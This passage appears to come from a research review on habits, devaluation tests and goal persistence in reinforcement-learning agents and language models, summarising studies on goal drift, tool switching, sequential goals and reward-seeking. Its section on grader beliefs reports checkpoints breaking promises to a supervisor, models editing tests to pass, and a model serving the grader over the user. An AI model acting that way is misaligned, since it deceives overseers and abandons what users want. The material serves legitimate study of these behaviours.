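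This may explain part of the conflict with Jang and colleagues' results. Reasoning can help a model keep track of an unusual but clear instruction. It seems less helpful when the model has to accept that a familiar kind of question has an unfamiliar answer, or none. The two tests also use different models and scoring methods, so this is only a plausible explanation.

*Inverse IFEval* also reports that the best of 32 attempts scored close to 90 per cent or higher for four of five models. This suggests the models could follow most of the instructions, but the measure is generous, because a model with only a 7 per cent chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 32 independent attempts about 90 per cent of the time.

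### Inheriting another agent's departure from its goal

The history in a prompt can also come from an agent that had the right task and stopped following it. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested this in a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, told the agent to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urged it to reduce emissions instead. The researchers measured drift by what the agent owned:

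drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that don't) / total money

Scores range from 0 for a fund invested entirely according to its goal to 1 for a fund invested entirely against it. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted, while the newer models almost never did. Menon and colleagues then had the newer models continue one of GPT-4o-mini's drifted histories for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking continued the drift and often increased it. The thinking versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically identified the correct goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

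The goal stayed the same in this experiment, so it resembles devaluation less than task replacement does. It shows that earlier actions can lead a model to deviate from an instruction that was present throughout.

In another version, the agent had to minimise emissions for 16 or 32 steps and then switch to maximising profit. Most newer models recognised when to switch. When they continued from a GPT-4o-mini history that included such a switch, many put new money into profitable stocks but did not sell the old environmental ones. If a fund has 80 million dollars in environmental stocks and 20 million in profitable ones after the switch, its drift score is 0.8. If the agent then puts another 25 million into profitable stocks and sells nothing, the score falls only to 0.64, even though all of the new investment served the new goal.

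These agents noticed the new goal and partly acted on it. They left the results of their earlier actions in place, which is a different failure from repeating those actions. Menon and colleagues found more drift after 32 steps than after 16 and suggest that longer histories may make drift worse. A simpler explanation could be that the agents had more old stock to sell after the longer phase.

Unclear instructions explain some of the drift. In the main experiments, the prompt stated that the agent had to use its whole budget, including stocks it already held. Without this statement, GPT-5-mini no longer recovered fully from GPT-4o-mini's history. Other models changed much less.

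In the experiment closest to task replacement, Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its system prompt to demand lower emissions. As in the tests by Liu and colleagues, no message announced the change. The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched to the new goal, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually did with thinking on. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking consistently kept to the old goal. Menon and colleagues could not tell whether these two had overlooked the new prompt or had read it and continued anyway.

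The effect of a drifted history also depends on the environment. Menon and colleagues ran similar tests in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages urged it to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered when given GPT-4o-mini's drifted history, and only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. Sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund, and the agent can fully correct an old ordering by making a new one, without having to sell earlier purchases.

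## How reinforcement learning changes a language model's readiness to switch

Reinforcement learning could make a language model either less or more ready to switch. The familiar action earns most of the rewards, so training might strengthen it until the model keeps repeating it after it has stopped working, but training might instead strengthen switching, because switching at the right moment also earns rewards. Qwen3-4B repeated the action for its old task more often after reward training, which suggests that training reduces readiness to switch, but this result comes from one small model. Researchers also don't know how strong an ordinary pretrained model's expectations were beforehand, or how soon it should switch when the evidence is ambiguous.

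### A puzzle with a known right answer

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, avoided this problem by inventing a puzzle world and training small language models only on that world. In each game, one to three obstacles block the exit from a room. An obstacle might be a locked chest with a key and a hammer next to it. The agent gets a reward of 1 if it leaves within a limited number of steps.

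In the normal world, the key opens the chest 80 per cent of the time and the hammer does nothing. In a changed world, the key never works and the hammer always does. A failed attempt produces the same message, "nothing", in both worlds, so the agent can't tell bad luck from a changed lock. If a share v of chests have changed locks, an ideal agent's belief that this lock has changed, after the key has failed k times, is

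belief = v / (v + (1 − v) × 0.2^k)

where 0.2 is the chance that a working key fails. With v = 0.05:

- after one failure, 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.21
- after two failures, 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.04) = 0.57
- after three failures, 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008) = 0.87

If the agent has time for only one more attempt, it wins with probability equal to the belief if it uses the hammer, and with probability 0.8 × (1 − belief) if it uses the key. The hammer is the better choice once the belief passes 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44. An ideal agent therefore tries the key twice and then picks up the hammer.

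The puzzle is closer to transition revaluation than to outcome devaluation, because the tool that opens the way out changes while the value of leaving the room stays the same. The agent discovers the change through its own failures, and this kind of change is familiar because changed locks appear throughout training.

The models learned from 9 million games by a scripted player, which switched tools with a probability equal to its belief. After two failures, the player used the hammer 57 per cent of the time, although using it every time would have won more games. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then trained the models further with GRPO, the group-based method described earlier, and compared each model before and after this training. The table shows the hammer's share of the total probability each model gave to the two tools.

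| Share of changed locks | Failures so far | Ideal belief | Before reward training | After reward training | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% | Key |
| 5% | 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% | Hammer |
| 30% | 1 | 68% | 67% | 84% | Hammer |

Before reward training, the models hedged almost exactly as the scripted player did. After training, they moved towards the better choice in every row, and on new problems they closed 74 to 95 per cent of the gap in reward between the original models and the best possible policy. Switching after one failure of a reliable key fell from 22 to 10 per cent, and an experimenter who tested only that case might have concluded that training had made the models rigid. The row below shows why one needs to know the better choice before calling a model rigid.

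### When the model rarely tries the new action

These models already used the hammer fairly often, which turned out to be essential for learning to switch. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, but the following holds either way. If one attempt in a group switches to the hammer and wins, the update makes switching more likely. If every attempt sticks with the key and fails, every reward equals the group's average, so every advantage is 0 and the update changes nothing, however many such groups the model goes through. The model still earns rewards for using the key on normal chests.

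The researchers made switching rare by mixing in games from a second scripted player, who tried the key four times before switching, which was too late to win in the reward training. They varied the mix so that the hammer followed two failures in as many as 1 in 23 decisions or as few as 1 in 23,000. At 1 in 23, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned to switch, but at 1 in 232 and below, none of the 90 runs did. Those models became more rigid, as the small probability they had given the hammer fell by between a quarter and a half.

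In most runs, the model learned to switch tools either on every kind of obstacle or on none. The researchers tested nine kinds of obstacle, each with its own usual tool, in 210 runs. The model learned to switch on none of them in 138 runs, on all nine in 53, and on only some in 19. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one kind of obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. It seems to have learned a general rule to try the other tool when the usual one fails. Nobody has yet examined the networks' internal activity to confirm this.

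Whether a run would succeed depended on how many groups could be expected to contain at least one winning switch. If q is the chance that a single attempt switches in time and wins, and each group has N attempts, then

expected successful groups = Σ [1 − (1 − q)^N], summed over all groups in the run

The researchers calculated the expected number of successful groups from the original model, before any reward training. In a curve fitted to 400 runs, a run with about 35 expected successful groups had a 50% chance of learning to switch. The chance was about 10% with 10 expected groups and about 90% with 80.

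Large groups did badly because every standard run had 102,400 attempts, so larger groups meant fewer problems. Only about 5 per cent of the chests had changed locks, and half of those problems allowed enough steps to try the key twice, use the hammer and leave. The table assumes, for illustration, that each attempt at such a problem had a 4 per cent chance of a winning switch. The last column gives the actual results.

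| Attempts per group | Groups in the run | Groups where a switch could win | Expected successful groups | Runs that learned to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25,600 | 640 | 96 | 9 of 10 |
| 16 | 6,400 | 160 | 77 | 9 of 10 |
| 64 | 1,600 | 40 | 37 | 3 of 10 |
| 256 | 400 | 10 | 10 | 1 of 10 |

With 256 attempts per group, almost every group that could succeed did, but there were only about ten such groups, and a second success in the same group adds little. After training on the same 400 problems eight times each, the model learned to switch in all 10 runs.

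The count also explains the 90 failures as a shortage of successes to learn from rather than an inability to learn. When the researchers gave models four or eight times as much training at the rarity level of 1 in 232, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch, and the formula had predicted 15.1. Extending training worked better than restarting it. At the same rarity, a long run from the original model succeeded in 9 of 10 cases, but when the researchers split that budget into eight fresh starts, only 3 of 10 cases had even one success.

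### From the puzzle to real models

The figure of 35 is specific to this puzzle and this way of training. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues repeated their tests with twelve changes to the training method or model size, and the count of successful groups always predicted the outcome better than a count of attempts or problems. But with a lower learning rate, a run needed two to three times as many successful groups. All the models were tiny, with at most 85 million parameters and a vocabulary of 108 words. The obstacles also all followed one pattern, which may be why learning spread so easily from one to the rest. A coding agent whose software library has changed faces many possible alternatives, while the models in this puzzle had only one, the hammer next to the chest.

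The researchers also tried the puzzle on OLMo-3-7B, an openly published language model. After one failure, its final version switched 95 per cent of the time when it had a weak expectation about the right tool and 74 per cent when it had a strong one. It switched more after a failure than the version before post-training. However, post-training also included supervised fine-tuning and training on preferences, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause of the change. The researchers could not run their reward training on the final model because it won only 60 per cent of normal games, mostly because it gave invalid commands.

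*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning OLMo 3 and Qwen models to make a chosen quotation more or less likely before reinforcement learning starts. A larger test might use the same approach to make a real model more or less likely to change course after a failure, without training it from scratch.

### Goals trained one after another

Developers usually train a model in several stages, and a goal from an early stage may affect what the model pursues after a later one. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied this in small agents that navigate mazes from images, not in language models. Each agent learned to reach an object of one colour and shape, such as a blue diamond, and most went on to train on a second object, such as a red cross. Brown and Young then put pairs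 of objects in new mazes and recorded which one each agent reached first.

The agents kept valuing the colour and shape of their first goal after training on a second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, and also valued crosses. This persistence appeared across 96 two-stage agents, whether or not the two goals shared a feature.

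An agent trained first on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Red already led it to the new goal, so it gained little from learning about the shape.

Brown and Young describe this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the values of the goal's features until they add up to a fixed total. In a simplified version, that total is 1, all features start at 0, and the agent detects colours and shapes equally well. After training on a red diamond, red and diamond are each worth 0.5. When the goal changes to a red cross, the cross already has a value of 0.5 because it is red, and training divides the missing 0.5 between red and cross.

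| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In the third row, the agent values a red diamond at 1.25 and a red cross at 1, so it would prefer its first goal to the one it has just trained on. The last two rows differ only in the order of training, and the shape that came first ends up with twice the value of the other. The order makes no difference with a blue diamond and a red cross, which share no feature. The real agents followed roughly this pattern, and order had a strong effect only when the goals shared a feature. They also responded to some features more than others, most to crosses and least to black, the colour of the maze walls.

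The order of the stages mattered less than which goals they included, though. The full model, fitted to all the agents, correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would prefer in 87.7 per cent of cases. Accuracy was 87.1 per cent for a version that ignored the order of the stages and 77.3 per cent for one that considered only the last stage.

These agents never saw the first goal go unrewarded, because it was absent from the second stage, so they had no reason to stop valuing it. Their old preferences are therefore not cached behaviour. Placing the old goal in the second-stage mazes without a reward would match the rat experiments more closely. Brown and Young trained some agents with unrewarded objects present, but left those agents out of their analysis of persistence. They also trained each agent only once, with one type of network and at most two stages, so their results justify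 looking for the effect in language models but don't show that it occurs there.

Earlier rewards can also affect how quickly a language model learns something new. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) compares two copies of the same model that received the same rewards in a game, but only one copy's rewards depended on its answers. That copy later learned a new task faster. Copies that had received no rewards learned about as fast as those whose rewards had not depended on their answers, so the difference seems to come from a benefit of control rather than harm from lacking it. This is some evidence against the idea that reward training always makes a model harder to change, but it concerns the speed of relearning, not the model's first choices after a change.

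### Changing what a model believes its grader rewards

When a language model trains with reinforcement learning, a grader (a program or another model) scores its answers. The model could learn to do what its user wants or what it predicts the grader will reward, and its behaviour looks the same as long as the two agree. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished these two possibilities by changing the model's beliefs about the grader, a method similar in spirit to instructed devaluation in people.

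The researchers first generated thousands of articles, memos and other documents that describe fictional preferences. In one set, the grader rewards Python code with list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list), while users prefer explicit loops. In the other set, the grader rewards explicit loops and users prefer list comprehensions. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set and gave both copies ordinary programming tasks that mentioned neither preference. The two copies should respond as follows.

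| What the model follows | Grader rewards comprehensions, users prefer loops | Grader rewards loops, users prefer comprehensions |
|---|---|---|
| A habit of writing comprehensions | Comprehensions | Comprehensions |
| The grader | Comprehensions | Loops |
| The users | Loops | Comprehensions |

The measure is the rate of comprehensions in the first copy minus the rate in the second. It is zero for a model acting purely from habit, positive for one that follows the grader and negative for one that follows users. Averages over several tasks use log-odds instead of percentages, because a rate near 0 or 100 per cent has little room to move.

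The documents have to give the grader and the users opposing preferences, because in early trials with only one preference, models inferred that others shared it. A model that learns that the grader likes comprehensions and starts writing them may be doing so because it has concluded that users like them too.

The test shares several features with the animal protocol. The model learned about the new reward away from the programming tasks, it received no reward during the test, and the copy with the opposite beliefs served as a control. The researchers also asked the models directly who preferred what, to check that they had learned it. But the model did not go through a first phase of learning to earn a particular outcome, and the fine-tuning could have changed more than the intended belief.

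Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. The unmodified model had leaned further that way, so the method still detected the change. The method is therefore more reliable for comparing a model before and after training than for determining what a single model follows.

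### Results across o3's training

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers tested three choices of coding style and made the grader's preferences conflict with those of users and OpenAI's leadership, and with a fictional EU law.

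Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the late checkpoint followed the grader more than the early one did, whichever of the other three the documents set against the grader. The two checkpoints differed much less when the documents set two of those three against each other, so the late one had not just become more responsive to documents in general. The increase in following the grader was clear on short Python tasks but uncertain on some others. On one set of programming tasks with ethical dilemmas, the early checkpoint probably favoured the grader over users more than the late one did.

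A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The agent needed a restricted tool to finish a programming task, but could get access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty. The other set swapped what the grader rewards and what the leaders want.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
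|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87 per cent before it saw any documents, so it may already have assumed that finishing the task earned reward. Once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it mostly kept its promise, even though the same documents said that the leaders wanted the task finished. In a second scenario, where the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, the difference was also small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

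Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had used reinforcement learning to train two models on programming tasks scored by automatic tests, and both learned to pass by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred list style was 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points. The documents did not mention editing tests, so the models had learned something broader than how to edit tests.

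### Other explanations for the rise

The late o3 checkpoint might simply have recalled the documents more often while working. In its longest responses on ten of the task sets, it mentioned their claims about 11 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent for the early checkpoint. All four checkpoints recalled the preferences about equally well when asked directly, so they differed in how often they recalled them while working. When Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only responses that recalled the preferences correctly, the shift towards the grader still grew. But this left at most 1.1 per cent of the early checkpoint's responses on any of those ten task sets, and none on several, so more frequent recall could still explain part of the rise.

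A simpler method is to state the grader's preference in the prompt. Both the early and the late checkpoint then shifted towards the grader, but the late one shifted no more than the early one, and less on many comparisons. Højmark and colleagues think a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test and try to work out what the evaluator wants. They found some such responses, and later checkpoints reasoned more about being evaluated. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would make it respond less to any statement in a prompt.

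Their case for preferring the documents is partly circular, though, because they distrust the prompts partly for not showing the rise they expected. The difference between the prompt and document results matters for devaluation tests on language models, since the same change in reward can have a different effect depending on whether the model reads about it in its prompt or learns it through fine-tuning. All the o3 results also come from a single training run.

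### Flexible, but for whom

By the standard of a devaluation test, the late o3 checkpoint did better than the early one, because it mostly stopped breaking its promise when doing so was no longer rewarded, unlike a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. This fits the key-and-hammer result that reward training can make a model more responsive to a change. However, the same checkpoint broke its promise in 87 per cent of cases when it believed that doing so was rewarded, even though its fine-tuning documents described leaders who wanted honesty.

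A model can therefore adjust readily to a changed reward and still not pursue what its user or developer wants. In one example that Højmark and colleagues selected, a user asked the late checkpoint for an odd number, but data attached to the request showed that a grader would reward an even one. The model chose the even number. It had no old habit to overcome, and it understood both the request and the reward.

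The same ambiguity affects task replacement. A shopping agent that selects red as soon as its task changes from blue to red may be following the user, or it may expect a grader to check for red. Its source-action persistence would be zero in either case. To distinguish the two, an experimenter would have to keep the user's request the same and change only what the agent believes the grader will reward. An agent that follows the user would still select red.

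## What a failed devaluation test shows about mechanism

A failed devaluation test is ambiguous because agents that work in different ways can all keep acting for an outcome that has lost its value. The term "cached behaviour" describes what such an agent does without explaining why. A passed test is also ambiguous, because the agent may be following either its user or its grader.

The usual explanation for a failed devaluation test is a cached value, like the 10 that the model-free learner in the six-state example kept for state 1 after the rewards changed. Researchers have proposed at least four others: a habit that grows through repetition alone, a series of actions that runs as one unit, poor knowledge of which action earns which outcome, and a planner that treats the devaluation as applying elsewhere. Each calls for a different remedy, so anyone who wants to correct the agent needs to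 know which explanation is right.

### Habits without stored values

Computational models of habit usually assume that the agent stores a value for each action and favours the action with the highest value. *Habits without Values* (Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, 2019) instead proposes that a cue can trigger a familiar action directly. On this view, habits form through repetition, whether or not the action brought a reward. A chapter by Miller, Ludvig and colleagues traces the idea of direct triggering to early psychologists such as William James and Edward Thorndike.

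In a simple version, each action has a strength between 0 and 1. When the agent takes an action, that action's strength moves a tenth of the remaining distance to 1, and the strengths of the others move a tenth of the remaining distance to 0. An action whose strength starts at 0 reaches 0.88 after 20 repetitions in a row. The rule does not use reward, so making the outcome worthless leaves the strength unchanged.

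An experimenter could tell this habit from a cached value by giving two actions the same reward but making the agent take one of them four times as often. The stored values would end up equal, while the habit strengths would settle around 0.8 and 0.2. An agent with cached values should choose the two actions about equally often, and an agent with a value-free habit should prefer the one it has practised more.

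The two kinds of habit are also undone differently. Amitai Shenhav explained in The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019) that relearning a value should be enough to change a value-based habit, whereas a value-free habit requires relearning the behaviour itself. An agent with a cached value can relearn it by taking the action and getting less reward than expected. In the simple version of a value-free habit above, a lower reward has no effect, and a strength of 0.88 falls below 0.5 only after the agent has done something else six times.

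Supervised fine-tuning of language models resembles the value-free account because it involves no reward. Fine-tuned agents that repeated the action for their old task therefore could not have cached a reward value from that training.

### Sequences that run as one unit

*Habits as action sequences* (Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine, 2014) proposes that habits arise within planning. With practice, the agent joins actions into sequences and then chooses between whole sequences, which is faster than considering every step. For example, a rat presses a lever, goes to the food tray, eats and presses again. After long training, going to the tray and pressing again may become a single unit, with the food in the middle. The planner stores one value for the whole unit, and that value does not change when the food becomes disgusting.

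An agent that relies on cached values should be insensitive to devaluation wherever the outcome occurs, whereas an agent that executes a fixed sequence of actions should be insensitive only to outcomes within the sequence. The second agent should also continue its sequence after something unexpected happens. Dezfouli and colleagues tested this last prediction with 15 people on a version of the two-step task, in which the first choice led to one of two slot machines and the second choice was which arm to pull. After a reward, people who repeated their first choice also tended to pull the same arm again, even if they had landed at the other machine, where that arm could be the worse one. They showed no such tendency when they changed their first choice, so the repetition was not simply due to a preference for that arm.

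The researchers also trained 20 rats extensively, delivering sugar water about 450 times. They then gave half the rats an aversion to it and let all of them press for ten minutes without reward. The two groups pressed about equally in the first five minutes (p = 0.91), but the averse rats pressed less in the last five (p = 0.016). The lack of reward should have discouraged both groups, so the averse rats could evidently still use what they had learned about the sugar water. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the sequences broke up once rewards stopped, though they acknowledge that the rats may have responded to a change of context. A test that counts only the first choice would miss such a recovery, though it is otherwise a sensible precaution with artificial agents.

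Rats that learn two actions often stay sensitive to devaluation even after long training. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* cites a classic study in which each action earned its own food. The sequence account can explain this result because a rat that uses two levers never settles into a fixed order of actions. The cached-value account can also explain it, because a choice between two closely matched actions may keep the planner in use. The finding doesn't favour either account.

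### Poor knowledge of what an action earns

A planner can also fail because it doesn't know which action earns the devalued food. De Wit and colleagues point to a study of patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Their failures to adjust were related to how well they knew which response earned which outcome, but not to how well they knew which response each cue called for.

Teaching the agent the reward for each action should correct this fault but would not weaken a habit. PlaNet's faulty model caused a related failure in LoCA.

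### A planner that fails the test

*Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice* (Garrett, Allan and Daw, 2023) simulates an agent that plans every choice and still fails a devaluation test. The agent assumes that the world has several contexts, each with its own rules about what leads to what. It infers the current context from cues such as the room, the presence of a lever and how a trial starts, then plans with the rules it has learned for that context.

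In the simulations, a good pellet gives a reward of 1 and illness gives −3. Suppose the agent has eaten 30 good pellets earned with the lever, and then 15 pellets that made it ill. For simplicity, assume the agent predicts the next pellet's effect from a plain tally of past pellets, and that not pressing the lever is worth 0.

| | All pellets in one context | Illness in a second context |
|---|---|---|
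| Pellets counted when the lever is present | 30 good, 15 bad | 30 good |
| Value of pressing | (30 × 1 − 15 × 3) / 45 = −0.33 | 1 |
| Choice at the lever | Does not press | Presses |
| Pellets counted when a pellet is free | 30 good, 15 bad | 15 bad |
| Value of eating | −0.33 | −3 |
| Choice when a pellet is free | Refuses | Refuses |

The agent in the right-hand column has no habit and no stored value for pressing. It calculates that pressing brings a pellet and that pellets are good, which was true of every pellet in the context it has inferred. A free pellet with no lever nearby resembles the illness trials more closely, so the agent uses that record and refuses to eat. (Strictly, this model treats the aversion as a change in transitions, because a pellet now leads to illness instead of pleasure.)

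The simulation shows that an animal can refuse the food but keep pressing the lever for a reason other than habit, which is the usual explanation. It also reproduces an experiment with real animals, in which an aversion acquired in a different place made them reject the food but did not reduce their lever pressing.

Long training can produce the same split within a single room. An agent that has eaten 60 good pellets finds the first bad one more surprising than an agent that has eaten 30, so it is more likely to infer a new context. In the simulations of Garrett and colleagues, the aversion reduced pressing after 30 training trials but had no significant effect on it after 60, and the agents refused free pellets in both cases. A planner that learned slowly, by pooling 60 good pellets with 15 bad ones, would value a pellet at (60 − 45) / 75 = 0.2, so it would keep pressing but would also eat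 the free pellets.

Garrett and colleagues don't claim that this explains every habit. The explanation works less well when experimenters devalue a food by letting the animal eat its fill, because the animal is still full during the test, and fullness could act as a cue to the context. It also fits poorly with experiments that weaken the link between pressing and food. An agent that inferred a new context would not expect pressing to produce food there, so it should press less.

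To test for this fault, an experimenter can devalue the outcome in surroundings that match the test as closely as possible, but without the action. Lowering the outcome's value in small steps might also help, since no single experience would then suggest a new context. If the failure comes from a cached value or a value-free habit, it should persist despite both changes. Language models are worth checking for this fault because they may learn of a devaluation in one format and face the choice in another.

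### Telling the explanations apart

Each row of the table below gives the expected results for an agent with only one of these faults. No two rows have the same results.

| Explanation | Prefers the more practised of two equally rewarded actions | Finishes a sequence after a surprise | Adjusts once taught what each action earns | Adjusts if the devaluation happens in the test context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
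| Cached value | No | No | No | No |
| Value-free habit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Action sequence | No | Yes | No | No |
| Poor outcome knowledge | No | No | Yes | No |
| Planner with separate contexts | No | No | No | Yes |

A cached value is the hardest of the five to establish from behaviour, because it is inferred by elimination when all four tests come out negative. A real agent may also have several faults at once.

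### Five attempts to overtrain people

Habits are supposed to strengthen with practice, so experimenters have tried to create them by training people for longer. De Wit and colleagues ran five such experiments between 2011 and 2016. The last column below shows how many times better the results fit a model in which training length does not affect people's sensitivity to devaluation than one in which it does. A number below 1 means the second model fits better.

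| Task | People | Training compared | Support for no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing pedals to avoid shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per cue | 1.8 |
| Pressing pedals to avoid loud noises | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per cue | 0.7 |
| Pressing keys for coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per cue | 4.0 |
| Pressing keys for snacks, in New York | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses | 4.0 |
| Pressing keys for snacks, in Amsterdam | 51 | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses | 3.7 |

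The first two experiments give little evidence either way. In the one with loud noises, people with the most training adjusted, if anything, better than those with an intermediate amount. The other three are moderate evidence that longer training made no difference. De Wit and colleagues caution that even longer training might have had an effect, and cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit.

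The two snack experiments copied the only earlier study in which overtraining had made people less sensitive to devaluation. According to *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026), two other research groups have since also failed to reproduce that study. In both groups' experiments, most people kept responding for a snack after eating their fill of it, even when training had been brief. The groups concluded that the task creates habits within a day, so further training can add little.

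Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They repeated the experiment with 107 people and made the devalued outcome cost money. Training for three days instead of one again made no difference, and far fewer people kept responding for the devalued outcome. Those who did were less likely to have understood that it now lost them money. In the data from the two earlier groups, people also responded more if eating had put them off the snack less. Some apparent habits were therefore probably failed devaluations. The earlier studies had checked that the snack became less appealing, but its average appeal in a group can fall even if some people want it as much as before.

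These failures suggest that researchers should not assume that training a machine for longer creates habits. They need to test after several lengths of training and confirm that the briefly trained copy has mastered the task. In the shock experiment, the people with only two trials per cue responded less to both signals during the test, so they may not have learned the task as well as the others.

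Getting the same test result at every training length doesn't rule out cached values either. The model-free learner in the six-state example had the correct values for its better route after three runs. A thousand more runs would not have changed them, because its prediction errors were already zero, and it would still have failed the reward swap. On the standard account, longer training matters in rats because control passes from a planner to a system that needs less computation, a change that an agent that never had a planner cannot make.

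People may also form habits and then override them. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which people responded habitually when they had to answer quickly but adjusted when they had more time. A rough equivalent for a language model would be to compare its immediate answers with its answers after written reasoning, although reasoning has sometimes made models less likely to act on a change.

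### A proposed experiment with a language-model agent

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose an experiment that also examines the agent's internal workings. Their example is compulsivity, the repetition of an action despite its unwanted consequences. One explanation is weak goal-directed control, where the agent has a poor record of which response leads to which outcome. The other is excess habit, where the link from a cue to a response has become too strong. They leave out value-free habits because these predict the same results as excess habit in this experiment.

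The experiment would go as follows:

1. Make identical copies of a language-model agent and reward them for responding to cues. Train one copy briefly and the other at length.
2. Devalue an outcome, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing it or by telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless.
3. Test the agent's responses without feedback.
4. Test whether it has learned which response earns which outcome.
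5. Silence the pathway in its network that leads from the cue to the response, and see whether the agent now adjusts.

The two accounts predict different results for an agent that keeps responding for the devalued outcome.

| Account | Brief or extended training | Knowledge of outcomes | After silencing the pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | Fails about equally after both | Impaired | Still fails |
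| Excess habit | Fails only after extended training | Intact | Adjusts |

If a strong habit was overriding a working planner, removing the habit should let the planner control behavior, but it won't repair a faulty planner.

The design does not cover all the rival explanations. Like an agent with excess habit, a planner of the kind Garrett and colleagues simulated would fail only after extended training and would still have a record of what each response earns. But silencing the direct pathway from cue to response could not make the planner adjust, because it has no such pathway. These results would match neither row, and the experimenter would need to vary the context of the devaluation to identify the planner.

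The model-free learner from the six-state example fits the first row in both behavioural columns, because it fails after brief training and stores no record of outcomes. It lacks goal-directed control, but the label "weak goal-directed control" leaves out that its choice comes from a cached value. Silencing would not help identify the cause, since removing the learner's only pathway would leave it with no basis for choosing.

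### What a model has read about habits

A language model's training data includes descriptions of actions becoming habits after long training. The model could produce the excess-habit pattern by imitating the behavior described, even if no pathway inside it had grown too strong. Experimenters don't need to consider this explanation for rats, which have no access to such descriptions.

To test it, Schulz and Scheuber propose a "told copy", the same model before the reward training, which reads a description of its supposed training history but receives no training. In a comparison of brief and extended training, one copy could read that it had practised briefly and another that it had practised at length. Both would then go through the same devaluation and test as the trained agents.

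If copies that were only told about the training show the same pattern as the trained agents, a description of the training is enough to produce it, and the pattern is not good evidence that the agents acquired a habit through reward. If the copies don't show it, the training had an effect that the description alone did not. For this second conclusion, Schulz and Scheuber also want evidence from another task that the copies can act on what they read about their training, which may be beyond a small model.

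Even then, the control is imperfect, because information in a prompt can affect a model differently from information in its weights, as happened in the o3 checkpoints. Rewards might also strengthen a character that the model learned from text, such as a person with compulsions, and comparison with a told copy doesn't rule this out. Schulz and Scheuber suggest running the same experiment on a model that has never been trained on language, since it would have no such character.

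They would also ask language models from other developers to predict the results. If those models predict the excess-habit pattern, observing it would not support that account. However, they explain elsewhere in the paper that such forecasts suit changes caused by text in a prompt, because the forecasting model can read that text. It cannot read a change in the weights in the same way, and a forecast from a summary of the training would show only that an observer can predict the experiment. The told copy is therefore the more useful control here.

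Silencing avoids the problem because the agent receives the same input with and without the pathway, so how the agent interprets the input can't explain a difference in its behavior. Schulz and Scheuber's argument depends mainly on this step. It is also the hardest step to carry out, because it requires separate parts for planning and habit, and current networks rarely have parts that researchers can tell apart.

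Schulz and Scheuber have not run the experiment. They reviewed 43 studies that describe machines in psychiatric terms or induce comparable states in them. None of the studies of models trained on text included a told copy, and neither did Schulz's own experiment among them, which tested whether control over rewards helps a language model learn later. Two language models coded the studies, and no human coder has checked the results.

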